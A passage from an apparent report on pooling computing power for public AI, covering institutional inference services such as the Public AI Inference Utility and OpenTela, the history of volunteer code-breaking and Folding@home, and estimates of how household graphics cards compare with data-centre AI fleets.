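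The size of the gap also matters, and it depends on how many chips the pool's members own. By Ord's formula, a tenfold gap improves each answer as much as five times the pre-training would, and a threefold gap as much as about twice the pre-training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists open-source AI, stolen weights and better algorithms among the possible threats to controls on computing, and asks how anyone would know that these had made the controls unworkable. Its first question about using more computing on each answer is what that implies.

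Finally, the argument depends on people caring about having more or better AI than someone else. A hospital that wants to translate its leaflets needs enough good translations, and it isn't harmed if a company can produce a hundred times as many. But a trading firm, an army or a team defending a network against hackers has opponents, and a hundredfold difference in computing power may decide the outcome even if both sides have the same model.

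## The view that institutions, not households, should do the pooling

Some supporters of pooling want universities, public supercomputing centres and middle-sized states to share the data-centre capacity they already run and use it to offer open models to the public. They would not include gaming cards in the pool.

Institutions have a good deal of computing capacity. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Japan's ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, and Switzerland's Alps, with more than 10,000 GH200s. The European Commission plans 19 "AI Factories" and up to five larger sites, with €20 billion of investment. The chips in these centres already have the fast links that tensor parallelism needs, and the owners are few enough to know each other and sign agreements.

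Most of these supporters have modest aims. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that because most national efforts can't reach the frontier, public systems should reduce dependence on commercial ones without trying to compete with them. Yao and colleagues share McKelvey's worry about control but apply it to public services, since a hospital or ministry has no say if a company such as OpenAI withdraws the model it relies on.

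### An Airbus for AI

Jacob Taylor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, and Joshua Tan, who founded the public inference service described below, propose a more ambitious plan in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*. They fear that if a few firms in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen come to control AI infrastructure, everyone else will have to choose between dependency and irrelevance. They think middle powers' best chance of keeping pace with the United States and China is to work together.

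Under the plan, countries would first expand the shared services that run open models for the public. They would then set up an international laboratory, with public and private members, to pre-train a family of open base models that anyone could adapt. Taylor and Tan cite Airbus as a precedent. In the 1970s, European governments pooled money and talent and coordinated their industrial policies to create an aircraft maker that could compete with Boeing. With a shared base model, they argue, companies such as Mistral and Cohere could shift up to 70 percent of their pre-training budgets to adapting models and getting them to users.

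Airbus is a fair precedent for governments jointly financing a rival to a dominant firm. But Airbus sells its aircraft, while the laboratory would give its models away, so its members would have to keep paying without sales to repay them, and voters might object. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, support public AI but point out that a country would have to be persuaded to fund something the whole world can use.

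The precedent also fits training better than inference, because Airbus's founders shared the cost of designing and building a plane, while each airline still pays for its own fuel. If Ord is right that the cost of AI is shifting towards running the models, Taylor and Tan's first step matters more than their second.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

Institutions have already taken that first step on a small scale. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published its training data and code along with the weights. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit project, serves Apertus and other public models over the internet.

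Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes how the service handles a request. A user types a question on the chat site, or a developer's program sends one directly. A global load balancer, software that spreads requests over many servers, passes it to a cluster donated by a partner. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, runs the model there and returns the answer. The servers all accept requests in the same format, so users needn't know which country's machines they are using.

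According to Public AI, the supercomputing centres don't serve the public themselves because they aren't set up to run a service around the clock. It also says the public laboratories that build models often lack the computing power and infrastructure to serve them reliably. The Utility supplies the website, the accounts and the routing.

Its current partners, as Public AI lists them, include public bodies and companies:

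- Swiss AI, AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre
- Amazon Web Services, Intel, and the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute

According to Public AI's *About us*, Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation fund the team. Donated GPU time and advertising subsidies support free access. The team hopes that states and institutions will provide long-term funding, and it has considered paid tiers. When Hugging Face (2025) added the Utility as a provider, developers could use it for free, at up to 20 requests a minute.

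The latest usage figures are vague. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, reports thousands of daily active users and thousands of simultaneous users at peak. The writers work for Amazon, Intel and the Utility itself, and they give no count of tokens or requests.

According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), the team aimed to serve about 2,500 people at once at launch, half the peak it attributes to Meta's Llama 3 launch. It planned to use three groups of eight Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's Zurich data centres, at a cost of about $124,000 in donated credits over three months. That is roughly $2.40 per chip per hour if all 24 chips ran without a break. Public traffic came in bursts, but batching kept the chips 70 to 80 percent busy, and the credits lasted far longer than expected.

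The Utility is only one way to use Apertus. Schlag (2026), one of the model's leaders, counted more than 2.7 million downloads by May. Downloads don't measure use, but some users do run the model on their own machines. The canton of Ticino uses it in-house to translate sensitive government documents (CSCS, 2026).

The model's quality matters as much as how many people can use it. Sanders and Schneier report that the first 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and compare it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, scored 77.3 percent on MMLU in Knoop and Holtmann's tests. Different test set-ups can shift such scores by several points, so the comparison is rough, but someone who only wanted good answers could probably have done as well at home. Apertus 1.5,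 which the Swiss team released in July 2026, can also read images and reason before answering. Schlag says the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### OpenTela: joining clusters without a coordinator

Scientific supercomputers are poorly suited to running a chat service. A researcher asks for some machines and gets them for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. A model server started this way shuts down when the time runs out, and the next one has a different address. Outsiders often can't reach the machine, because the centre's network lets it open connections but not accept them.

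Yao and colleagues built OpenTela to hide these difficulties. It runs beside ordinary serving software such as vLLM and needs no special permission from the centre. A request goes through these steps:

1. A researcher who has time on a cluster starts a model server through OpenTela. The new node contacts a known member of the network and announces its chips and its model.
2. The nodes pass this news to one another, and each keeps a complete copy of the directory showing which node runs which model.
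3. A user's request reaches a public entry node, which searches its own copy of the directory for nodes with the right model.
4. The entry node removes every provider that is missing from the user's list of trusted ones.
5. It picks one of the remaining nodes, by default at random, and forwards the request. If that node fails, the entry node tries another.

If a node fails after it has started sending an answer word by word, OpenTela can't continue the answer on another node, so the user's program has to send the request again.

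The directory has no master copy, so no single machine's failure destroys it. An earlier version kept a central database, which became a bottleneck. Some central control remains, because only software signed by OpenTela's maintainers can join, and the Swiss researchers reach the network through a single address.

The trust list keeps requests away from providers the user hasn't chosen, but it can't be used to verify what a chosen provider does. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls a machine could replace the serving program or record prompts without OpenTela detecting it. The list works if the user has some other reason to trust the owner, as a Swiss researcher might trust the national centre. It would help much less among anonymous households.

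The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, has used OpenTela for more than 22 months. In that time, OpenTela has served 13 million requests and 15 billion tokens from 142 models to over 1,000 researchers at several institutions.

OpenTela performed well in tests. On one chip running a very small model, it added 1.4 to 1.7 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. With the entry node in Frankfurt and the model in Switzerland, it added about 3.5 milliseconds, nearly all of it network travel time. Yao and colleagues also ran up to 64 GH200 chips and shut down nodes at random. Total output rose and fell roughly in line with the number of working nodes, and no user received an error.

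These results are weaker evidence for pooling between institutions than they seem. The Swiss deployment joins three clusters with different hardware and management software, but all three belong to the Alps supercomputer, and messages between them take less than a millisecond. The researchers also measured connections as far as Jülich, where OpenTela raised the delay from 19 to 34 milliseconds on one route, which is still fast enough to send whole requests between sites. But there is not yet evidence from regular use that centres in different countries will keep lending each other chips.

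The usage records do support one argument for sharing. Yao and colleagues compared each model's busiest minute with its average over the minutes when anyone was using it. Traffic in the busiest minute was at least 13 times the average for the 15 models with the sharpest peaks, and 88 times for one of them. A centre that buys enough chips for the average will be overwhelmed at busy times, and one that buys enough for the peak will usually leave most of them idle. Several centres can cover each other's peaks if these come at different times, but records from one research community can't show whether they would.

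The same records also complicate the case for national independence. Two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for about 13 billion of the 15 billion tokens. The Apertus versions among the 20 most-used models accounted for under 2 percent, although Apertus came out shortly before the published records end. The researchers had public hardware but mostly used it to run models from large companies, which could stop releasing new ones.

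### Proposals to link Europe's centres

*Federated Compute for Europe (EuroAI)*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, complains that some European computing centres have long queues while others have spare chips. It attributes this to incentives. Funders judge most centres by the grants they win and the projects they host, so a centre gains little by lending out unused capacity.

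Under the proposal, each centre would publish its free capacity, and software would match waiting jobs to it by agreed rules. These would consider how long a job has waited and how important it is, and would give better access to centres that have lent more. Any centre could withdraw at any time. Two or three centres could start with batch jobs, which don't need immediate results. The scheme is unsuitable for jobs tied to local data, and it can't help much when every centre is full.

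This is a member's suggestion, not Commission policy. It names no centre that has agreed to take part and gives no figures for the idle capacity. The builders of public models are at a similar stage with joint development. At their second summit in Lausanne, they were still asking how to make global collaboration work in practice, according to EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*. Current AI, a partnership that began at the 2025 Paris summit, is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI, and it has built a trial chatbot on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

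Public centres acting alone have moved faster. CSCS now offers open models to Swiss academics. MeriTalk's *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers* reports that Argonne National Laboratory in the United States runs models from Google, Meta and OpenAI on its own supercomputers for researchers at other national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In both cases one owner shares its machines with many users, which is simpler than persuading several owners to combine theirs.

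### The Amazon problem

In *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI promises to show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech". Yet Amazon, one of the largest owners of data-centre chips, is among the Utility's main hosts. In the Zurich system that Jourdan and colleagues describe, Amazon's services also check users' logins, store the data and filter prohibited topics. The data stay in Switzerland, but on machines owned by an American company. When the first credits ended, the team kept the service going by adding servers with Intel processors in the same Amazon region.

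Supporters can reply that the Utility could leave. Anyone may run Apertus and vLLM elsewhere, and during the launch Exoscale and Jülich handled a significant share of the traffic. The team moved most of that traffic to Zurich within a week for a live demonstration at an Amazon event, and could presumably move it back if the other partners had enough free chips.

The essay *Public AI* offers a more general defence. It treats how public a model is as a matter of degree and accepts that some dependence on commercial cloud companies and chip makers is unavoidable. Even Alps runs on Nvidia chips. On this view, a public model is better than a closed one even when both run on Amazon's machines, because the public can inspect it and move it elsewhere.

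That is a good answer to worries about losing access to a model, but a weaker one to worries about who owns the chips. Donors can stop donating, and free credits give the Utility no right to capacity when demand is high. OpenTela's Swiss deployment is stronger on ownership because a public body owns the hardware. Public ownership doesn't guarantee public control, though. Sanders and Schneier note that the scientists behind Apertus deliberately keep the project independent of political institutions, so citizens have less say over it than over a public water company.

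### How large these systems are

Public AI doesn't give a total for the hardware its partners donate, so a direct comparison with a commercial laboratory's fleet isn't possible. The 24 chips planned for Zurich are only part of the donated hardware.

Sanders and Schneier report that the Swiss AI Initiative receives ten million GPU-hours a year on Alps. That equals about 1,140 chips running continuously. Training Apertus, including related experiments, took perhaps ten million GPU-hours, a full year's grant. Leading laboratories have fleets many times the size of Alps.

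Usage differs even more. DeepInfra (2026), a company that hosts open models for businesses, claims to process nearly five trillion tokens a week. At that rate, it would process OpenTela's 15 billion tokens in about half an hour. The largest AI companies are much bigger than DeepInfra.

But OpenTela's total reflects how much a thousand researchers used it, and the hardware could have produced more. The 15 billion tokens, which include prompts as well as answers, average about 360 a second over the 16 months of published records. Public centres could serve many more people if they set aside more chips, but they would have to take those chips from other uses. At CSCS, the new inference service draws on academics' project computing allocations, which leaves them less computing time for work such as simulations.

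## What volunteer computing has achieved, from the DES challenges to Folding@home

People have run volunteer computing projects over the internet since the early 1990s. The clearest evidence of what they can do comes from four code-breaking contests between 1997 and 1999. Volunteers using ordinary PCs worked on the same kind of problem as a purpose-built machine, and both sides published their speeds.

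### Why a key search divides perfectly

The contests concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling messages that the US government adopted in 1977 and that banks still used twenty years later. A DES key is 56 bits long, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Anyone with a scrambled message can try the keys one by one, which cryptographers call a brute-force search.

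To test a key, a computer decrypts part of the message with it and checks whether the result could be text. *Cracking DES* (1998), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, calculates how often a wrong key would pass. Ordinary text uses perhaps 69 of the 256 possible byte values, and a wrong key produces nearly random bytes, so each byte has roughly a one-in-four chance of looking like text. The chance that all eight bytes in a block do so is (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. Testing a second block cuts false matches by the same factor. Of the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys, only about 17 million pass both tests by accident, few enough for one PC to examine more closely.

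Each test is independent of the others, so a thousand computers can each search a different range of keys and finish in a thousandth of the time, without exchanging anything with one another.

In January 1997 the encryption company RSA Data Security offered $10,000 to whoever decoded a DES message. Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, wrote a search program in his spare time and organised volunteers under the name DESCHALL. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998), by two of his fellow organisers, describes how it worked. One server tracked which blocks of keys the volunteers had searched. A volunteer's program fetched a block, tried every key in it and, if none worked, reported "not found" and fetched another. Blocks held between about 4 million and 1 billion keys, and the program adjusted the size until a block took about half an hour.

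The server was an outdated PC on a 28.8-kilobit-per-second line, and it easily handled about 10,000 volunteers' machines. If each machine reported every half hour, the server handled five or six exchanges a second, and the line could carry about 650 bytes per exchange.

Anyone can check a correct key by using it to read the message, but a report of "not found" can't be checked that way. A faulty or dishonest machine could report that it had searched a block when it hadn't, and if that block contained the key, the project would miss it. DESCHALL's program therefore sent back extra data calculated during the search, which let the server confirm that the machine had done the work.

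### 96 days or 140?

A DESCHALL volunteer's 90-megahertz Pentium with 16 MB of memory, slow even then, found the key shortly before midnight on 17 June 1997. Curtin and Dolske date the start of the contest to 28 January, 140 days before the key was found and 141 before the public announcement. McLellan (1997), on a cryptography mailing list, quotes a scientist at RSA's research arm who also counted 140 days. Many accounts, however, say that the project took 96 days.

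The shorter figure almost certainly covers only the time volunteers spent searching. Ninety-six days before 17 June is 13 March. Curtin and Dolske's graph of keys searched starts in mid-March, and the data sheet that Verser (1997) attached to the *DESCHALL Press Release* dates the winning version of the program to 12 March. This is an inference, because neither account gives the first day of searching.

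Nine days after the win, William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, told a congressional committee that it had taken "78,000 computers 96 days to break one message". But 78,000 was the number of internet addresses that had ever contacted the server. No more than about 14,000 took part on any one day, and in early April fewer than 1,000 a day did. The volunteers tested 17.7 quadrillion keys, an average of 2.1 billion per second over the 96 days. A 200-megahertz Pentium could test about 1 million per second, so about 2,100 such PCs running without a break would have done the same work.

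Several obstacles limited participation. American export rules on encryption software excluded everyone outside the United States and Canada. Volunteers had to find and install the program themselves, and many stopped contributing when they restarted their computers. A Swedish team and an internal team at the computer maker Silicon Graphics ran competing searches of the same keys. According to McLellan, Peter Trei, who had proposed the contest, estimated that the three teams together could have broken a key every 25 days at their peak speeds.

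Many specialists already believed that intelligence agencies could break DES, a standard that protected bank transfers, but volunteers with no budget were the first to do it in public. Officials treated the result as a sign of DES's strength. Louis Freeh, director of the FBI, told the same committee that joining thousands of computers for four months to read one message was no help in a kidnapping case.

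### A $250,000 machine against tens of thousands of PCs

The EFF considered this testimony misleading because it assumed that a code-breaker would use ordinary computers. DES runs much faster on chips designed for it than as software. The EFF therefore commissioned a machine, later nicknamed Deep Crack, from the firms Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies.

While they were building it, distributed.net, a volunteer group formed in 1997, won RSA's next contest in February 1998. McNett (1998), one of its organisers, announced the win in *The secret message is*. He gave the time as 39 days, but his start and end times are a little over 40 days apart. The group was unlucky and had to search 88 percent of the keys, whereas DESCHALL had needed only a quarter. At its peak, it searched 34.4 billion keys per second, equivalent to nearly 42,000 Pentium PCs running at full speed.

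In July 1998 Deep Crack won the third contest in 56 hours. Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project* describes a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips in six recycled computer cabinets, controlled by one PC. The project cost less than $250,000. Tech Monitor reported at the time that distributed.net had only just begun handing out its software when the EFF announced the result.

| Contest won | Winner | Time taken | Share of keys tested | Average keys per second |
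|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | DESCHALL, up to 14,000 machines a day | 96 days of searching | 25% | 2.1 billion |
| February 1998 | distributed.net | 39 days | 88% | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | Deep Crack | 56 hours | 25% | 88 billion |
| January 1999 | Deep Crack and distributed.net together | 22 hours 15 minutes | 22% | 199 billion |

DESCHALL and Deep Crack each tested about 17.7 quadrillion keys, but Deep Crack did so 41 times as fast. Distributed.net came much closer to Deep Crack's speed. At its peak rate from February, it would have needed six days to test that many keys, 2.6 times as long as Deep Crack took.

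The EFF needed a design team and $250,000 to build Deep Crack. Matching it by buying PCs would have taken about 88,000 Pentiums running at 200 megahertz. Even at $1,000 each, they would have cost $88 million, about 350 times the machine's budget. Distributed.net's organisers paid almost nothing, because tens of thousands of volunteers contributed computers they already owned.

By January 1999, the volunteers' PCs were together faster than Deep Crack, and the two joined forces for the last DES contest. *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins* (Schram, 1999) includes a note from the EFF that puts their combined speed at 220 billion keys per second, with 80 billion from Deep Crack. (The note says millions, but it must mean billions.) Nearly 100,000 PCs supplied the other 140 billion, or 64 percent, although Deep Crack found the key. The volunteers would not have kept their lead against a determined opponent.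 According to Cryptography Research, most of the cost of Deep Crack was one-time research and design, so a second copy would have been much cheaper, while the volunteers could only double their speed by recruiting another 100,000 PCs.

The hardware comparison only partly applies to AI. Each of Deep Crack's chips did the work of about 50 Pentiums because Pentiums are badly suited to DES, whereas gaming cards are well suited to running language models. An H100 reads data from its memory less than twice as fast as an RTX 5090. Nvidia's newer data-centre chips do so more than four times as fast as the RTX 5090, which is still far less than Deep Crack's fifty-fold advantage. A company's advantage over an AI pool comes more from how many chips it can buy, how it connects them and how it keeps them busy than from the chips themselves.

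### Larger numbers and longer keys

Volunteers had already shown in 1994 that they could contribute to a problem that doesn't divide completely. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher had published a scrambled message and a 129-digit number, N. Anyone who found the two prime numbers that multiply to make N could read the message. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a slightly smaller number would take 40 quadrillion years with the methods of the day.

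The method that eventually succeeded looks for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and the largest number that divides both x − y and N is often one of the two primes. Finding such a pair takes a huge collection of partial results, which more than 600 volunteers gathered on about 1,600 machines over six months. Each partial result was easy to check and independent of the others. The organisers then combined them into x and y in a single large calculation on one supercomputer. In 2015 one person factored the same number in about a day, using a better algorithm and about $30 of rented cloud computing.

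Distributed.net moved on to longer keys, and its search for a 64-bit key for RC5, another RSA cipher, ended in 2002. As with DESCHALL, the number of volunteers overstates the computing power. Fisher (2002), in *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64*, counts more than 331,000 volunteers but puts their processing power at that of roughly 46,000 desktop PCs of the time.

The group has been searching for a 72-bit RC5 key since December 2002. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so this search is 256 times as large as the previous one and 65,536 times as large as a DES search. By March 2026 the volunteers had covered 15.7 percent. At their mid-2025 pace they would need almost 36 more years to try every key, though they could find the right one at any time. RSA withdrew its prize in 2007 and distributed.net put up its own. Some volunteers will evidently keep going for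 decades for little reward, but their numbers haven't grown fast enough to finish the larger search.

### SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home

Scientific projects drew far more people than code-breaking did. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 1999, sent volunteers short stretches of radio-telescope recordings to search for signs of alien transmissions. More than five million people took part before the project stopped sending out new work in March 2020. Its developers also built BOINC, a general program that lets volunteers choose among many scientific projects. Scientific results are harder to check than a decryption key, so BOINC can send the same job to several machines and compare the results.

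Folding@home is the most useful precedent for AI because each step of a protein simulation, like each step of a language model's answer, depends on the one before. This makes it impractical to split one long simulation among thousands of homes. The project's scientists therefore run many short simulations from different starting points, one per machine, and combine the results statistically to estimate how the protein moves over longer periods.

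When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Folding@home turned to the virus's proteins, and more than a million people joined. In April 2020 it announced a speed of about 2.4 exaflops, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined. For a while its servers couldn't prepare and send out jobs fast enough to keep all the volunteers' computers busy. Participation fell steeply as the emergency passed, and the project now runs at a small fraction of its peak speed.

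An H100 can do 60 to 70 trillion calculations per second at the precision such simulations mostly use. On paper, the largest volunteer pool in history was equivalent to 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, three or four times the number of chips in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. This comparison overstates the pool's capacity for AI, because an H100 is much faster at the lower precision that language models use. The pool also reached that size only during a global emergency, when many people were confined to their homes. An AI service that people rely on every day can't count on such a surge, so it would have to plan around the number of volunteers who stay or give them another reason to stay, such as credits or pay.

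### What an AI workload would need to have in common

Key searching suited volunteers for several reasons that AI work may not share.

DESCHALL's messages were tiny. Chen and colleagues report that a model split by layers across machines must send 100 kilobytes per step, which would have taken 28 seconds over DESCHALL's line. An answer of a thousand tokens requires about a thousand such transfers at every boundary between machines.

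The DES search also needed almost no memory. The PC that found the key tested about 250,000 keys per second, a quarter of the speed of a better machine, so it did a quarter as much useful work. But a computer that can't hold a useful share of a language model's layers contributes nothing, however long it runs.

Nobody was waiting for any particular block of keys, so when a volunteer switched off a computer, the server could give its block to someone else later. Every machine also had keys to test day and night, while a chat service has quiet hours when volunteers' chips would sit idle and earn nothing.

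Secrecy didn't matter in the DES challenges because RSA had published the encrypted message. When EFF announced its machine, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, said that "vast Internet collaborations cannot be concealed" and so could not be used against real secret messages. A person who asks an AI model about an illness or a legal dispute has the same need for secrecy as a code-breaker working on a real secret message.

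Some AI work could still meet these conditions. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of a published conjecture, written in a formal language that a simple program can check. Each home graphics card could hold a complete copy of a small model and try different approaches. At the 1,683 tokens per second that Knoop and Holtmann measured on an RTX 5090, a card would produce about 3 million tokens, or 12 MB of text, in half an hour. Uploading all of it at 20 megabits per second would take only about five seconds. The card could also discard failed attempts and send only a proof that passed the check, which anyone could then verify, as they could a DES key.

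DESCHALL's organisers knew they would find the key if they searched all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, but a pool of small models would still have no such list to work through. Its machines may repeat one another's mistakes, and if the model isn't good enough to find the proof, adding volunteers may never produce one.

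## How much computing power lies outside the largest fleets

Even at its peak, Folding@home had little computing power compared with today's AI industry. How much larger a pool could grow depends on how much hardware its members could contribute and how much the biggest companies already have. Researchers have counted the companies' chips fairly carefully, but their estimates of everyone else's are much rougher.

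### Counting the chips in data centres

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines one H100e as the top speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100e.

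Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI chips, splits it among the models using remarks from earnings reports, and divides by estimated prices. A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provides a partial check. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, outside China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

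Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million H100e were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

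### Owning, renting and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies, and Epoch AI credits rented chips to the company that owns them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e. The deal transferred the use of those chips from xAI to Anthropic without changing who owned them.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 20 to 30 percent of the computing power running at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, adds the laboratories inside Google and Meta and gives a range for each. It lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI.

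| Laboratory | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 38 percent of the 16 million running.

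The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. Anthropic has published no such figure, so the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. It may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, or the memo may be wrong.

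More than half of the world's AI chips therefore probably serve somebody other than these five laboratories, but that doesn't make them available to a pool. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and the cloud companies rent others to businesses. A pool could rent some too, but it would then depend on the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

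The 29 percent that the five largest owners don't hold comes to about 5.8 million H100e. Some of it is in other large fleets. SpaceXAI has about 0.6 million, and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which would be roughly 0.8 million H100e at the average efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia chips. That leaves about 4.4 million for Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Epoch has no complete breakdown of these smaller owners. A pool of institutions would have to find its members among them, and many already need their chips for their own work.

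### The graphics cards that nobody has counted

Epoch's sales figures leave out gaming cards, the main hardware that households could contribute. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimates that makers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards for desktop PCs in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Adding the previous three quarters brings the total to about 48 million cards in a year.

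The number of graphics cards in use is less certain. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (Jon Peddie Research, 2024) forecast 119 million by 2028. The firm's latest forecast is 193 million by 2030, although it expects annual shipments to fall. As a rough check, if makers ship about 40 million cards a year and each stays in use for four years, there are 160 million. None of these figures includes gaming laptops. *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecasts 3 billion graphics processors across all PCs by 2029, most of them basic ones built into the main processor. Peddie expects 12 percent of PCs to have a separate one. Twelve percent of 3 billion is 360 million, which is probably too high an estimate of the number of separate processors.

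A graphics card also needs enough memory to hold the model. Sixteen gigabytes is enough for a model of about 20 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, with room for a few conversations. In Valve's July 2026 survey of PCs used with Steam, its game store, 36 percent had at least 16 GB of graphics memory and 47 percent had 8 GB or less (TechRadar, 2026).

The 36 percent figure looks too high. The reported share of users with a 16 GB card rose from 6.8 percent in August 2025 to almost 26 percent less than a year later, and HotHardware attributes the result to a quirk in how Steam examines PCs. PC Gamer (2026) noted that Valve has admitted its software misreported the memory of some cards. When a PC has two graphics processors, the software now records whichever has more memory, which may be a slow built-in one that borrows memory from the rest of the computer. The survey is also voluntary,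 and its results can jump. *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* (Khan, 2026) reports that one card's share rose from 2.87 to 9.42 percent in a single month. By July no card had more than 3.9 percent, so most of that increase had vanished.

### From cards to a pool

The capacity of a household pool is the product of five numbers: the number of cards in use, the share with enough memory, the share of those whose owners join, the share of the day each card runs, and the speed of a card compared with an H100. The table shows low, middle and high cases.

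| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in use | 120 million | 180 million | 360 million |
| Share with at least 16 GB | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Share of those owners who join | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the day each card runs | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Speed per card, by arithmetic (H100 = 1) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Speed per card, by memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| **Pool, by arithmetic** | **270** | **32,000** | **3.2 million** |
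| **Pool, by memory bandwidth** | **270** | **49,000** | **2.9 million** |

The speeds are those of three Nvidia cards: the 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti, the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 4090. The RTX 5070 Ti does about 350 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 896 GB per second from memory, compared with 3,350 GB for an H100. The high case for running time matches the 18 idle hours a day that the company Darkbloom gives for Macs. The shares assumed to join are guesses. Folding@home's million or so volunteers would equal about 0.6 percent of the middle case's 180 million cards, though many volunteers had no such card.

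In the middle case, the pool is about as large as Folding@home was at its peak and equals 0.2 percent of the computing power running in data centres. In the high case, the pool is larger than any single laboratory's share, but it would need 13 million owners whose cards were, on average, as fast as an RTX 4090, the top gaming card of its generation.

The high case is about 12,000 times the low one. The share of owners who join accounts for a factor of 100, nearly as much as the other four numbers combined. Better hardware surveys would narrow the range, but it would still be very wide.

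If every eligible card ran all day, the middle case would come to 6.5 million H100e measured by arithmetic and 9.7 million measured by bandwidth. That is a third to a half of all data-centre chips sold by the end of 2025. It is well below the Hugging Face chief executive's estimate that the world's devices have two to three times the capacity of its data centres, though he also counted phones and less powerful PCs.

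This proportion is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of data-centre computing power tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. Home cards get faster with each generation, but Peddie expects makers to ship slightly fewer each year. If the data-centre stock triples again, it will reach about 60 million H100e by the end of 2026, and even the 6.5 million would be only a ninth of that.

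### Could a quarter of America's home PCs match Anthropic?

In June 2026 a claim circulated online that pooling a quarter of American home PCs would provide 1.25 to 2.5 billion billion calculations per second (exaFLOP/s), enough to match Anthropic's computing power.

At 8-bit precision, which Epoch uses, that speed equals 630 to 1,260 H100s. An H100 does half as many calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so if the claim refers to those, the pool equals about 1,260 to 2,530 H100s. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 470 to 1,900 times the pool's claimed computing power.

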